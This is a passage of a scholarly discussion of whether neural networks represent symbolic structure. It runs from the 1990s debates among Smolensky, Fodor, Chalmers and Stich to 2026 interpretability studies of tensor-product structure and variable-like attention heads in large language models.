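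Smolensky designed tensor products rather than finding them in trained hidden units, partly because he thought the learning methods of the time were too weak to produce representations of linguistic structure. His work gave hidden-unit analysis a precise hypothesis about what structure in a vector might look like, and it shows why some of the earlier evidence is weaker than it seems. In Elman's plots, relative clauses followed the same path as the main clause, but in a shifted position. A shift is the addition of a vector, and addition cannot bind fillers to roles, because (John + agent) + (Mary + patient) is the same sum as (Mary + agent) + (John + patient).

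He also denied that the method amounts to a classical system built out of units. He wrote that networks that merely implement symbolic programs would be faster and tolerate hardware faults better, but would be "just as brittle". He wanted the network to process the pattern for a sentence by satisfying many weak constraints at once, rather than by applying a series of rules that take the sentence apart. He drew a comparison with particle physics, where discrete families of particles have exact and approximate symmetries but exist within continuous mathematical spaces.

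### The missing constituents

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the constituents of a tensor product are not actually present in the network. When the network represents "John loves Mary", its units have the activities 3.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 1.0. No unit has the activities in the table's first row, which exist only in the analyst's calculation. In a classical system, the symbol for John is present whenever the sentence is, and can cause what happens next. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that an imaginary constituent cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain why thought is systematic.

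This objection has some force, because the same four activities are also the sum of (3, 2) in the role (1, 0) and (−1, 1) in the role (0, 1). Infinitely many other decompositions are possible, so the four numbers alone are not enough to identify the one with John and Mary.

The connections to later units can pick out the component, though. Suppose a later layer has the weights that recover the agent. If Sue replaces Mary as the patient, the activities of all four units change, from 3.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 1.0 to −0.2, 1.4, 2.8 and 0.4, but the later layer still receives (1, 2). It responds to changes in the agent but not in the patient. If an experimenter can alter one component and get exactly the change in behaviour that a change of agent should produce, it seems unreasonable to deny that the component makes a causal difference. Fodor and McLaughlin also required the part to be physically present,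 and the two sides disagreed about whether systematicity needs that.

A classicist can also answer that once the network has recovered (1, 2), it has an explicit symbol for John and works classically from then on. Chalmers accepted this, writing that a network that always has to extract the parts before using them is essentially an implementation of a classical system.

Fodor and McLaughlin also repeated the 1988 demand that a theory make systematicity unavoidable, which would apply even if the components were causally effective. Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent "*a* loves *b*" exactly when it can represent "*b* loves *a*", but he could just as easily wire one that pairs the first thought with something unrelated. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, pointed out that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis was correct, it was doubtful that any existing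 connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

Chalmers thought that comparing networks with different wiring was the wrong test. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. He asked instead whether a system would become systematic under any normal conditions of development. He conceded that connectionists had described networks with the right property but had not explained how development reliably produces it. Classicists also have to explain systematicity, because a programmer can easily write a classical program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". Symbols with parts do not guarantee systematicity without further assumptions about the rules that use them.

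### Structure without stored parts

Also in 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality, of which tensor products have only the second. A representation has concatenative compositionality if it contains the representations of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. It has functional compositionality if there are general, reliable procedures for building it from its parts and for recovering them, whether or not it contains them.

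A simple example encodes sentences as numbers. It assigns 1 to John, 2 to *loves* and 3 to Mary, then uses these values, in word order, as powers of the first three primes. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. The code is functionally compositional because factoring the number into primes recovers the words, but it is not concatenative because no digit of 2,250 stands for John. Bechtel and Abrahamsen present codes of this kind as one of three connectionist responses to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The others are to build explicit rules and representations into a network, and to have networks learn to use external symbols, such as spoken words.

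The distinction doesn't settle the dispute, because a network might hold the information in a form it cannot use. Chalmers tested for this possibility with sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive versions ("Michael is loved by John"). Each of the three positions could take one of five words, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

He encoded the sentences with a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), designed by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack. Each word is a pattern over 13 units. The network takes three such patterns on 39 input units, compresses them into 13 hidden units and must reproduce all three on 39 output units. The compressed pattern is as long as the pattern for one word, so it can serve as an input in another round. An active sentence takes one round, but a passive one takes more because the network compresses phrases such as "is loved"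 before combining them with the rest. Every sentence becomes a list of 13 numbers, which the output half of the network can turn back into words.

A separate network with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units then learned to turn compressed active sentences directly into compressed passive ones. Chalmers trained it on 75 of the 125 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. The reverse task, from passive to active, also produced no errors on new sentences. A network that had only memorised the 75 training pairs would have failed on nearly all the new ones.

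Tensor products show how such a direct operation can work. In the four-unit example above, let *x* and *y* be the activities of either pair of units, and replace them as follows:

new x = 0.96x + 0.28y

new y = 0.28x − 0.96y

Applied to "John loves Mary", the weights turn 3.0 and −1.0 into 2.6 and 1.8, and 2.0 and 1.0 into 2.2 and −0.4, which gives the pattern for "Mary loves John". The same weights swap agent and patient for any two fillers, and no group of units ever holds the pattern for John or Mary alone. Contrary to what Fodor and McLaughlin had claimed, a process can respond to structure without first extracting the parts. Chalmers's patterns came from training and need not have this simple form, but his result shows the same thing for a task the network had to learn.

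Chalmers took the experiment as proof that a network can process structure without in any sense implementing a classical method. The scores alone do not establish that. Training might have led the transformation network to unpack the sentence in its hidden layer. Each of the three words is one of five possibilities. Three on-off units can distinguish five words, so nine of the 13 hidden units could in principle hold all three words separately. Chalmers's paper describes no analysis of this layer. To find out whether it unpacks the sentence, someone would have to record its activity for all 125 sentences and check whether the same group of units always indicates the subject, regardless of the verb and object.

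The test was also easier than it looks. Each word occurred in a given position in 25 of the 125 sentences, so a random training sample of 75 would include about 15 of these, and almost certainly every word appeared in each of its positions. The network never had to passivise a sentence with a familiar name in an unfamiliar role, whereas Elman tested his network on a familiar word, *boy*, in a new role. The RAAM had also learned to encode all 250 sentences, including those in the test. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a follow-up study, Chalmers had noted that the RAAM generalised poorly when trained on only a sample of them. The study attributes this mainly to how he coded the words, and reports 100 per cent generalisation with a different code.

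Chalmers used training only to obtain a network that could form the passive. He said the experiment was not a model of learning, since people do not need to encounter more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

He also argued that even if networks could handle combinations only by implementing a classical theory of them, they would not be implementing a classical theory of the mind, because perception, memory, motor control and much else depend little on such combinations. As an analogy, he imagined two behaviourists in the 1950s telling the founders of cognitive psychology that any theory that accounts for conditioning must be an implementation of behaviourism. Conditioning is only one of the things a theory of mind has to explain. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses connectionism as a whole, but in making it he concedes the point about language and reasoning,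 where Fodor and Pylyshyn had pressed it.

### A classical appearance and a new theory

Chalmers had tried to show that networks can handle structure in a way that does not look classical. *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* uses the logic network to argue that even a network whose interior looks very classical can provide a theory of cognition that nobody can dismiss as an implementation.

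A network can implement a theory only if the theory already exists. The logic network's rule for modus ponens resembled the one in textbooks, but its default rule, that an argument with "or" is valid unless something else about it stands out, did not come from a textbook. No one had proposed that people judge arguments this way, and no one had built the rule into the network. If analysis reveals a procedure that classical theorists had not thought of, the network has contributed something to psychology, contrary to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that implementations contribute nothing.

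A classicist can reply that a new theory discovered through a network may still be a classical one. The rule "If the argument contains 'or' and nothing else stands out, answer 'valid'" could be written as one line of a conventional program. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical architecture by its constituents and by processes that respond to them, regardless of who discovered the procedure. Pointing to new theories successfully defends networks as a source of theories, but it leaves open whether the architecture behind a theory is classical.

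One could respond that the network applies its rules without storing an expression for them, and that the connective alone affects eight of its ten hidden units. But this response relies on the untidy parts of the network, not on its classical appearance. That appearance may be uncommon anyway, as Piercey and Dawson argued in their reply to Berkeley.

Whether people reason by the default rule is a separate question, which their errors could help to answer. If they do, they should mistake invalid arguments with "or" for valid ones more often than the reverse, especially when they have little time to find the features that count against an argument.

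### Sixteen propositions in one network

The most radical interpretation of distributed representation came from philosophers interested in belief. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's 1988 paper, Stich suggested that folk psychology would be in trouble if Smolensky's programme succeeded.

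In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain kind of network turns out to be the right model of human memory, there are no beliefs. They built a network to illustrate the argument, but did not claim that beliefs do not exist. They noted that opponents of connectionism might be happy to reverse the argument and conclude that, because beliefs exist, this kind of network is the wrong model.

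They argued that people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states with meanings and effects. A person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also affect a person's reasoning while another does not. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used.

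Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned by back-propagation to judge 16 propositions true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

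Ramsey and colleagues could not point to any part of Network A that stored "Dogs have fur". Each answer depended on many weights and biases, all of which also affected many other answers. They then trained Network B on the same propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. Both networks could represent someone who believes that dogs have fur, but connectionist theory describes no feature that all such networks share. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a given belief played a part in a network's answer.

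Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered whether a belief might be a pattern of hidden-unit activity. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units had activities of about 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12, and each proposition produced its own pattern. But the pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition, and a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Identifying the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern would not help, because all such dispositions depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is idle. If this is right, cluster analysis and banding analysis can reveal passing thoughts at most, because they examine activity and not what the weights store.

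The published input codes raise doubts about the example. Eight input units encode the feature. The three features that fish have (scales, fins and gills) each turn on two of these units, while the four that dogs and cats have (fur, paws, fleas and legs) each turn on four or six. A single rule therefore gives all sixteen answers. A statement about dogs or cats is true if at least four feature units are on, and a statement about fish is true if only two are on. The rule also gives the correct answers about cats' legs and cats' scales. Neither a network that had learned this rule nor a classical program that used it would have a separate part for "Dogs have fur". The example therefore doesn't show whether the beliefs are inseparable because storage is distributed or because the task did not require sixteen separate facts.

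The added proposition can be separated from the others in a way that Ramsey and colleagues did not mention. The code for "eggs" turns on two input units that are off in all the other propositions, so the weights from those units affect only the answers to questions about eggs. One could teach Network A the new proposition by changing only the four weights from one of these units so that the hidden units respond as they do to "Fish have scales". The other sixteen answers would not change. In Network B, too, these connections are active for "Fish have eggs" and inactive for the rest, which is close to what common sense expects of a belief. They would also be active for "Dogs have eggs", so they are better described as storing something about eggs than as storing one proposition. Still, the claim that it is senseless to ask what part the added proposition plays is too strong, even for the network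 built to illustrate it.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden system of separate storage would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely. The feature code for eggs is too special a case to show this.

### Clark's replies

Andy Clark used cluster analysis to answer the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three versions of NETtalk had completely different weights, but cluster analysis grouped their hidden-unit patterns into nearly the same tree. Networks with completely different weights can therefore belong to one kind at a higher level of description, where psychology could state its laws.

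Stich and Ted Warfield defended the original argument in *Reply to Clark and Smolensky*. The NETtalk result is limited evidence against their position because the three networks learned from the same text. Their trees show only that different starting weights lead to similar patterns. Networks A and B had different training sets, and people who believe that dogs have fur differ in almost everything else they have learned. Clark's reply works only if the trees match in those cases too. This would be easy to check for Networks A and B by comparing the distances between their patterns for the sixteen shared propositions.

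Even if the networks' trees matched, that would not show that they held the same beliefs. A network trained to reject "Dogs have fur" also produces a hidden pattern for that sentence, so the sentence would have a place in its tree. An analyst could tell whether the network accepts the sentence only from its branch, which may add little to what the output already shows. Clark's point works better for categories, such as vowels, than for single beliefs.

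He also proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted the same way without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur, but not without believing that there had been a crash. The test requires no separate state inside the network. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objected that it fails when a person has two sufficient reasons. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then count the belief about the train as having no effect, even though it was the one he used.

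The same difficulty would arise in Network A. If one retrained it without "Dogs have legs", it would probably still accept "Cats have legs", because the other propositions about dogs and cats support the same rule. The test measures whether a network needs a training item, but it cannot identify what produced a particular answer.

Finally, Clark questioned whether common sense makes any claim about what is inside the head. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he held that having beliefs means behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing beliefs. He added two conditions to exclude cases such as a robot that works from an enormous table of responses. A believer must be able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a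 review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) replied that his cat probably fails the first condition, but that his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. He thought that philosophers, himself included, should stop announcing what ordinary people mean by "belief" and find out empirically.

By then Stich had abandoned part of his own argument. In his answer to Clark, he wrote that even if common sense is wrong about how beliefs work, it doesn't follow that there are none. Early astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets they described existed. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* similarly argues that quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday view of tables and chairs, yet nobody infers that there are none. So the network of sixteen propositions is better evidence about how information can be stored than about whether people have beliefs.

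### Predictions and findings

The interpretations lead to different expectations about what analysts should find, and each of them has at least one result that it handles badly.

| Interpretation | Findings it predicts | Result it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters show only similarity, and systematic processing needs classical parts | Networks fail on some new items, as when Elman's network stopped predicting *boy* as an object | 50 correct passives out of 50, unless the hidden layer unpacked the sentences |
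| Symbolic descriptions are approximately true | Patterns for a word or a grammatical state vary with context, and memory for nested clauses fades gradually | Some trained networks matched a small automaton exactly |
| Wholes can have usable structure without containing their parts | A network transforms compressed sentences directly and does so correctly for new ones | The encoder generalised poorly from a sample of sentences with the original word codes |
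| A network can look classical and offer a new theory | Rules that only partly match the textbook, such as the default for "or" | Few value-unit networks have bands that look classical |
| Distributed storage leaves no separate beliefs | Adding one proposition to the training set changes weights throughout the network | Some weights in Network B serve only questions about eggs |

The exact automata do little to weaken Smolensky's argument, which was about symbols that combine, because the states of an automaton have no parts. The passives are a serious problem for Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that structured processing requires explicit constituents, though an analysis of 13 hidden units could make that problem worse or remove it.

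The best-known findings fit all five interpretations in the table. These findings include NETtalk's division between vowels and consonants, Elman's division between nouns and verbs, the direction in his network that encoded the subject's number, and the bands for the three logical connectives. Under all five interpretations, a network can respond similarly to inputs that call for similar outputs and keep information that its task requires.

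## The 2026 DISCOVER tests of symbolic structure in language models

Smolensky designed tensor products himself instead of finding them in trained networks, but in 1990 he predicted that if networks ever learned language, someone would still have to explain how they represent it. He and three colleagues attempted an explanation in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026). They looked for tensor products in trained networks whose designers had not built any in, including large language models. Their method, DISCOVER, replaces a network's activation vectors with vectors calculated from symbols and checks whether the network still gives the right answers.

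### A formula in place of an encoder

The simplest test used a recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the letters and compresses them into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, receives only this vector and writes out the reversed list. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. The 64 numbers must therefore record which letters the list contains and in what order. The analysis has five steps:

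1. Record the encoder's vector for each list.
2. Describe each list as a set of fillers in roles. The fillers are the letters, and the roles are positions, such as "first".
3. Give every filler and every role a vector of 20 numbers, and calculate an encoding for each list from the formula below. Each product has 400 numbers, which the weights W convert to 64, and b is a constant vector.
4. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the calculated encodings are as close as possible to the recorded ones. The network itself does not change.
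5. For new lists, give the decoder the calculated vector instead of the encoder's, and count how many lists it still reverses without error.

encoding ≈ W(filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

The result depends on what counts as a role, so McCoy and colleagues tried five schemes.

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles | Accuracy after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | second from left, third from right | 21 | 99.98 per cent or more in all ten copies |
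| Right to left | third from right | 6 | nearly as high |
| Left to right | second from left | 6 | low |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 | lower than for both directions |
| No positions | the same for every letter | 1 | poor |

Counting positions from the right suits this task because the decoder has to produce the last letter first. The neighbour scheme, which Rumelhart and McClelland used in their past-tense model, did worse than the two-directional scheme even though it had by far the most roles, so having many adjustable values doesn't guarantee a good fit.

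The formula is also restrictive. With left-to-right roles, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z, because the terms for Q and S cancel. A trained network need not satisfy such equations, and the low score for left-to-right roles shows that the method can fail.

A cluster tree of the same encodings would show which lists have similar vectors, but it would not give the vector for a new list or show how much of the information the decoder needs depends on those similarities. The substitution test does both, because the decoder receives only the calculated vectors.

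McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with three tasks (copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends) and four types of network. Two were transformers, the type behind most language models. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each item of its input, and components called attention heads pass information between these vectors. In one of the two transformers, the researchers forced the whole list into a single vector. With two-directional roles, the average accuracy after substitution was 97.3 per cent for the worst of the twelve combinations of task and network and above 99 per cent for the others. The researchers also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on the original order. The scheme without positions worked reasonably well for these networks, as expected if the method detects order only where a network relies on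 it.

### The vector for a period

Language models divide text into tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and every layer computes a vector for each token. Because no single vector is designed to represent a whole sentence, McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the final period, the first point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied seven models with public weights, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b.

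To test whether the period's vector encodes the sentence, the researchers first trained separate networks to reconstruct the text from it. Only word-for-word matches counted as correct. Accuracy was perfect for sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, and typically above 85 per cent for lists of three to five nouns and above 50 per cent for more complex sentences.

The researchers then gave these networks calculated vectors. For simple sentences, a formula using the roles "subject", "verb" and "object" gave perfect accuracy. For lists, a formula using positions counted from both ends did about as well as the real vectors. For complex sentences, word positions worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained the reconstructing network to output a grammatical analysis. The period token's vector therefore seems to store mainly word order.

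The calculated vectors worked better than the real ones on the complex sentences. The reconstructing network was right 71 per cent of the time with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model, and 96 per cent with calculated vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has an imperfect form of symbolic structure and that the formula removes the imperfections. Giles and colleagues had a similar result in the 1990s, when the automaton they extracted from their networks made fewer errors than the networks did.

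The explanation is plausible, because the reconstructing network learned only from real vectors and must depend on something the formula preserves. But the word "imperfect" implies that whatever the formula leaves out is noise. Fitting a formula this way averages out everything the chosen roles do not predict, which could include information about the sentence's meaning that helps to predict what comes next but not to repeat the sentence.

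### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

The tests from the 1980s and 1990s show what a newly trained network can read from a language model's vectors, but not whether the model uses that information. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS-20b perform six tasks using calculated vectors in place of its own. Three of the tasks were evaluating expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, and predicting the output of short Python programs. The other three were changing a sentence into the passive, into the present tense, and into a question. With its own vectors, the model scored 76 per cent on the logic problems, 94 per cent on passives and over 96 per cent on the rest.

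The researchers replaced the vector of every token that varied from problem to problem, in all 25 layers, and had the model answer using the substitutes. They compared a scheme without positions, schemes based on word position, and schemes with task-specific roles, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter of list x". They also varied whether a token's vector encoded only that token or all the preceding ones too. For every task, the best scheme used task-specific roles and included the preceding tokens. With that scheme, accuracy was at most about 2.4 percentage points below that of the original model.

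For every task except the logic problems, the winning scheme had more roles than any other, which may have helped. But the number of roles does not fully explain the results, because for code a scheme with 99 roles did slightly better than one with 1,329. On the three language tasks, the scheme based on word position did nearly as well as the winning one, so substitution alone is weak evidence that the model represents grammar and not just word order.

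The arithmetic result also shows that the formula describes how the model stores a problem but reveals little about how the model solves it. The formula adds a separate term for each token. It can store the two numbers in 3 × −4, but it has no term that depends on both, and so no separate place for their product. GPT-OSS still gave nearly as many correct answers, so it presumably did the multiplication later, while writing its answer, where the researchers had left its own vectors in place. McCoy and colleagues limit their claims accordingly, comparing themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather but not how feathers grow.

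### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If the formula is right, researchers should be able to change one part of a representation without changing the rest. In *the clever doctor helped the lawyer*, the filler "clever" has the role "adjective of the subject". McCoy and colleagues subtract the term for "clever" in that role and add the term for "clever" as adjective of the object. The model then behaves as if its input had been *the doctor helped the clever lawyer*. The edit alters the vectors of several tokens, because the vector of every later token also contains some information about "clever".

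The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and on average 90.3 per cent had the intended effect. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. In the tense task, moving an adjective worked in 98 per cent of cases and moving a relative clause in about 96 per cent.

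Such edits might only move a word from one numbered position to another. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

*The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.*

*The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.*

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence would also work on the other. With pairs like this one, the edit designed for a sentence worked at least 94 per cent of the time, and the edit designed for the other sentence almost never worked. With relative clauses the difference was sometimes much smaller, and in one condition the wrong edit worked 61 per cent of the time. The model's representation of these sentences is therefore largely grammatical but depends partly on word order.

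Elman had not tested whether his network used the direction that encoded the subject's number. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that finding information in a model's activity establishes only a correlation. They cite a later experiment in which erasing information about number made a language model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The edits to GPT-OSS go further because they produce a specific new answer instead of an error. They also weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of a tensor product exist only in the analyst's calculation and can't cause anything.

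### Combinations withheld from the fit

A model could pass all these tests without combining fillers and roles. It might have one vector for "doctor as subject" and an unrelated one for "doctor as object", as if they were two different words. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected to codes of this kind.

To distinguish the two possibilities, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain combinations when fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it to letter lists that never began with A but had A in other positions. The formula should still predict the vector for a list that begins with A if the network builds its vectors from a code for A and a code for "first", but not if the network has an unrelated vector for each combination.

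Even then, the decoder could sometimes be right by luck. If a list contains three withheld combinations, three letters and three gaps remain once the other letters are in place, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill the gaps. A guess is therefore right one time in six, or one time in *n*! for *n* withheld combinations.

Accuracy was well above this level for eleven of the twelve combinations of letter task and network type, for the middle layers of all seven language models, and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. In the trials that McCoy and colleagues used to choose their settings, GPT-OSS scored between 94 and 100 per cent on those five tasks with two withheld combinations. It scored 43 per cent on arithmetic, where guessing should give 50 per cent or possibly more, since swapping two numbers multiplied together doesn't change the answer. The arithmetic vectors fit the formula well, but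 there is no good evidence that GPT-OSS composes them from separate codes for number and position.

McCoy and colleagues ran a control experiment with two encoders. One was a tensor product by design, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each letter in each position. They trained decoders to copy lists from both. When the fit included every combination, DISCOVER approximated both encoders well, although the second had no composition. When they withheld some combinations, it succeeded with the first encoder and failed completely with the second. High accuracy after substitution is therefore not evidence of composition by itself, and the claim that language models compose their representations depends mainly on the results for withheld combinations.

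The test often worked only when the researchers added a penalty that discouraged the fit from using more dimensions than it needed. In trials with three of the language models, accuracy on withheld combinations was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. Without the penalty, the fit can memorise each combination separately. The penalty cannot create a regularity that the model's vectors lack, so the need for it is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

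### Roles chosen by the analysts

McCoy and colleagues chose the fillers and roles from their knowledge of arithmetic, logic, Python and English grammar, then used DISCOVER to test their choice. An earlier version, which Soulos and others published in 2020, learned its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues preferred to fix the roles and study only how the network represents them. The danger, as with Berkeley's lists of definite features, is that a description can succeed even though it contains distinctions that the network does not make. If a network records only positions from the left, a formula whose roles combine positions from the left and the right will still fit it perfectly, since the positions from the right can go unused. The results therefore show that some tensor product fits, but not which one. Several other proposed methods of binding symbols in vectors are special cases of the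 same formula, so DISCOVER can't distinguish between them either.

None of the fillers was a structure with parts, such as a relative clause. Tensor products can represent such nesting, but McCoy and colleagues left it for later work. To move a relative clause, they had to edit the terms for many words one by one, because their formula has no single term for the clause. The success of that edit shows that GPT-OSS keeps track of each word's grammatical position, but not that it handles the clause as a unit.

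The most serious limit concerns systematicity, because the researchers withheld combinations only from the fit. The networks had already learned from lists and sentences that contained them. Networks often do poorly when experimenters withhold combinations from the training itself. McCoy and colleagues recall an experiment in which Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had encountered *hedgehog* only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. Elman had found the opposite with *boy*, though only for part of the training.

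McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations they have encountered. Their example is a table that stores one learned vector for each word. Training might arrange the vectors so that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* equals *queen*, but if *queen* never occurred in the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. If large networks work like this, their composition results from having learned each combination, so it cannot explain how anyone understands a combination for the first time, which was what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained.

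### Variables in attention heads

DISCOVER examines representations but not the processes that use them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied such a process in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used the two patterns from Marcus's experiment with infants, ABA (*ga na ga*) and ABB (*wo fe fe*). Given two complete examples made of random words, followed by the first two words of a third example, the model supplied the missing word correctly 95 per cent of the time.

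Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. In early layers, heads at the last word of each complete example find the earlier word that matches it and mark the last word as an A or a B, largely regardless of which word it is. In middle layers, a second group uses these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. In later layers, a third group retrieves the word that has that role in the unfinished example. In programming terms, the heads assign values to variables, apply a rule to the variables, and look up the value of the result.

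To test the account, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word has different roles. *Cat* is an A at the end of *cat dog cat* and a B at the end of *dog cat cat*. Copying the output of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other shifted the model's prediction toward the other rule's answer. Disabling the most important heads in any of the groups soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while disabling less important heads in the same layers had no such effect until nearly all were gone. Each of these two tests used only 20 prompts. The outputs of the first two groups still contained traces of the particular words, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. The experiment also does not test Marcus's objection, which concerned items outside the range of training, because the words came from the model's own vocabulary.

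Yang and colleagues suggest that their results may vindicate the old claim that human cognitive abilities require symbol processing of some form. A follow-up study makes that harder to maintain. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same two rules and measured how often swapping one rule's internal code for the other's changed the answer to match. With a vocabulary of 500 words or more, the swap worked almost every time. With 100 words it worked in 5 per cent of cases, although the networks solved new problems correctly. They had apparently found another solution, based on simple word statistics, and developed a swappable code only after much longer training. Teaching them ten rules instead of two raised the figure from 5 to 95 per cent.

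The type of network made little difference. A plain feedforward network without attention scored 100 per cent in all five runs, though Li and Webb do not know how it represents the rule. Their transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama. Varied training data can therefore lead very different networks to develop something like variables, but a network can answer correctly without them, so correct answers alone are poor evidence for either side.

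### Approximate symbols and human minds

McCoy and colleagues take a position between two older ones. Eliminativists expect theories of the mind to do without symbols, and implementationalists expect any successful network to contain an exact symbol system. The researchers defend what they call limitivism, the view Smolensky took in 1988, that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. Their edits to GPT-OSS had an average success rate of 90.3 per cent, which they cite as evidence that the model processes its symbols only approximately as a true symbol system would.

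That figure can't support so precise a conclusion. An edit may fail because the model's structure is inexact, or because the analysts' formula describes an exact structure inexactly. The analysts assumed, for example, that every layer encodes the same fillers and roles, which they admit is probably false. Better roles might raise the success rate without any change in the model. The evidence against pure eliminativism is stronger, because it depends on edits and withheld combinations succeeding far more often than they should without such structure.

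A year earlier, McCoy co-wrote an article with a rather different emphasis. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that recent networks weaken the case for symbols in human minds. The traditional argument was that people combine ideas freely, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples, and that only a symbol system could do this. Language models now do much of it too. They can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, and about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Griffiths and colleagues still see gaps, since small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, but people are not perfectly systematic either.

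They keep symbols for describing the problem a mind solves, not the steps by which it solves it. For example, someone interpreting a sentence has to respect its grammar, however the brain does this. Networks also acquired these abilities from language, computer code and other data that symbol systems had produced.

The argument requires that the networks work without symbols. If GPT-OSS combines words by binding fillers to roles, and Llama completes patterns using variables, their success does not show that such abilities are possible without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues wrote that the case for symbols in mental processes could recover if researchers learned how networks implement symbolic systems. DISCOVER begins to show how they might, but it provides no evidence about people. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person hears or reads perhaps 10 to 100 million,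 so the two may develop similar abilities in different ways. McCoy and colleagues suggest applying their method to recordings of brain activity, but they have not yet done so.

Even with a perfect fit, there would be disagreement about whether to call the result classical. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that the brain has language-like representations but that they are not classical, because neurons do not encode or process information digitally. By that standard, a tensor product in continuous vectors would not be classical however well it predicted a model's behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not mention digital encoding in their definition. They required that processing respond to how parts are arranged, and the edits to GPT-OSS are good evidence that the model's processing does. They also required that the parts be present. Whether the model meets that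 requirement still depends on whether a component counts as present when it is spread across thousands of numbers and mixed with others in every one of them.

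## What present interpretability repeats and which objections still apply

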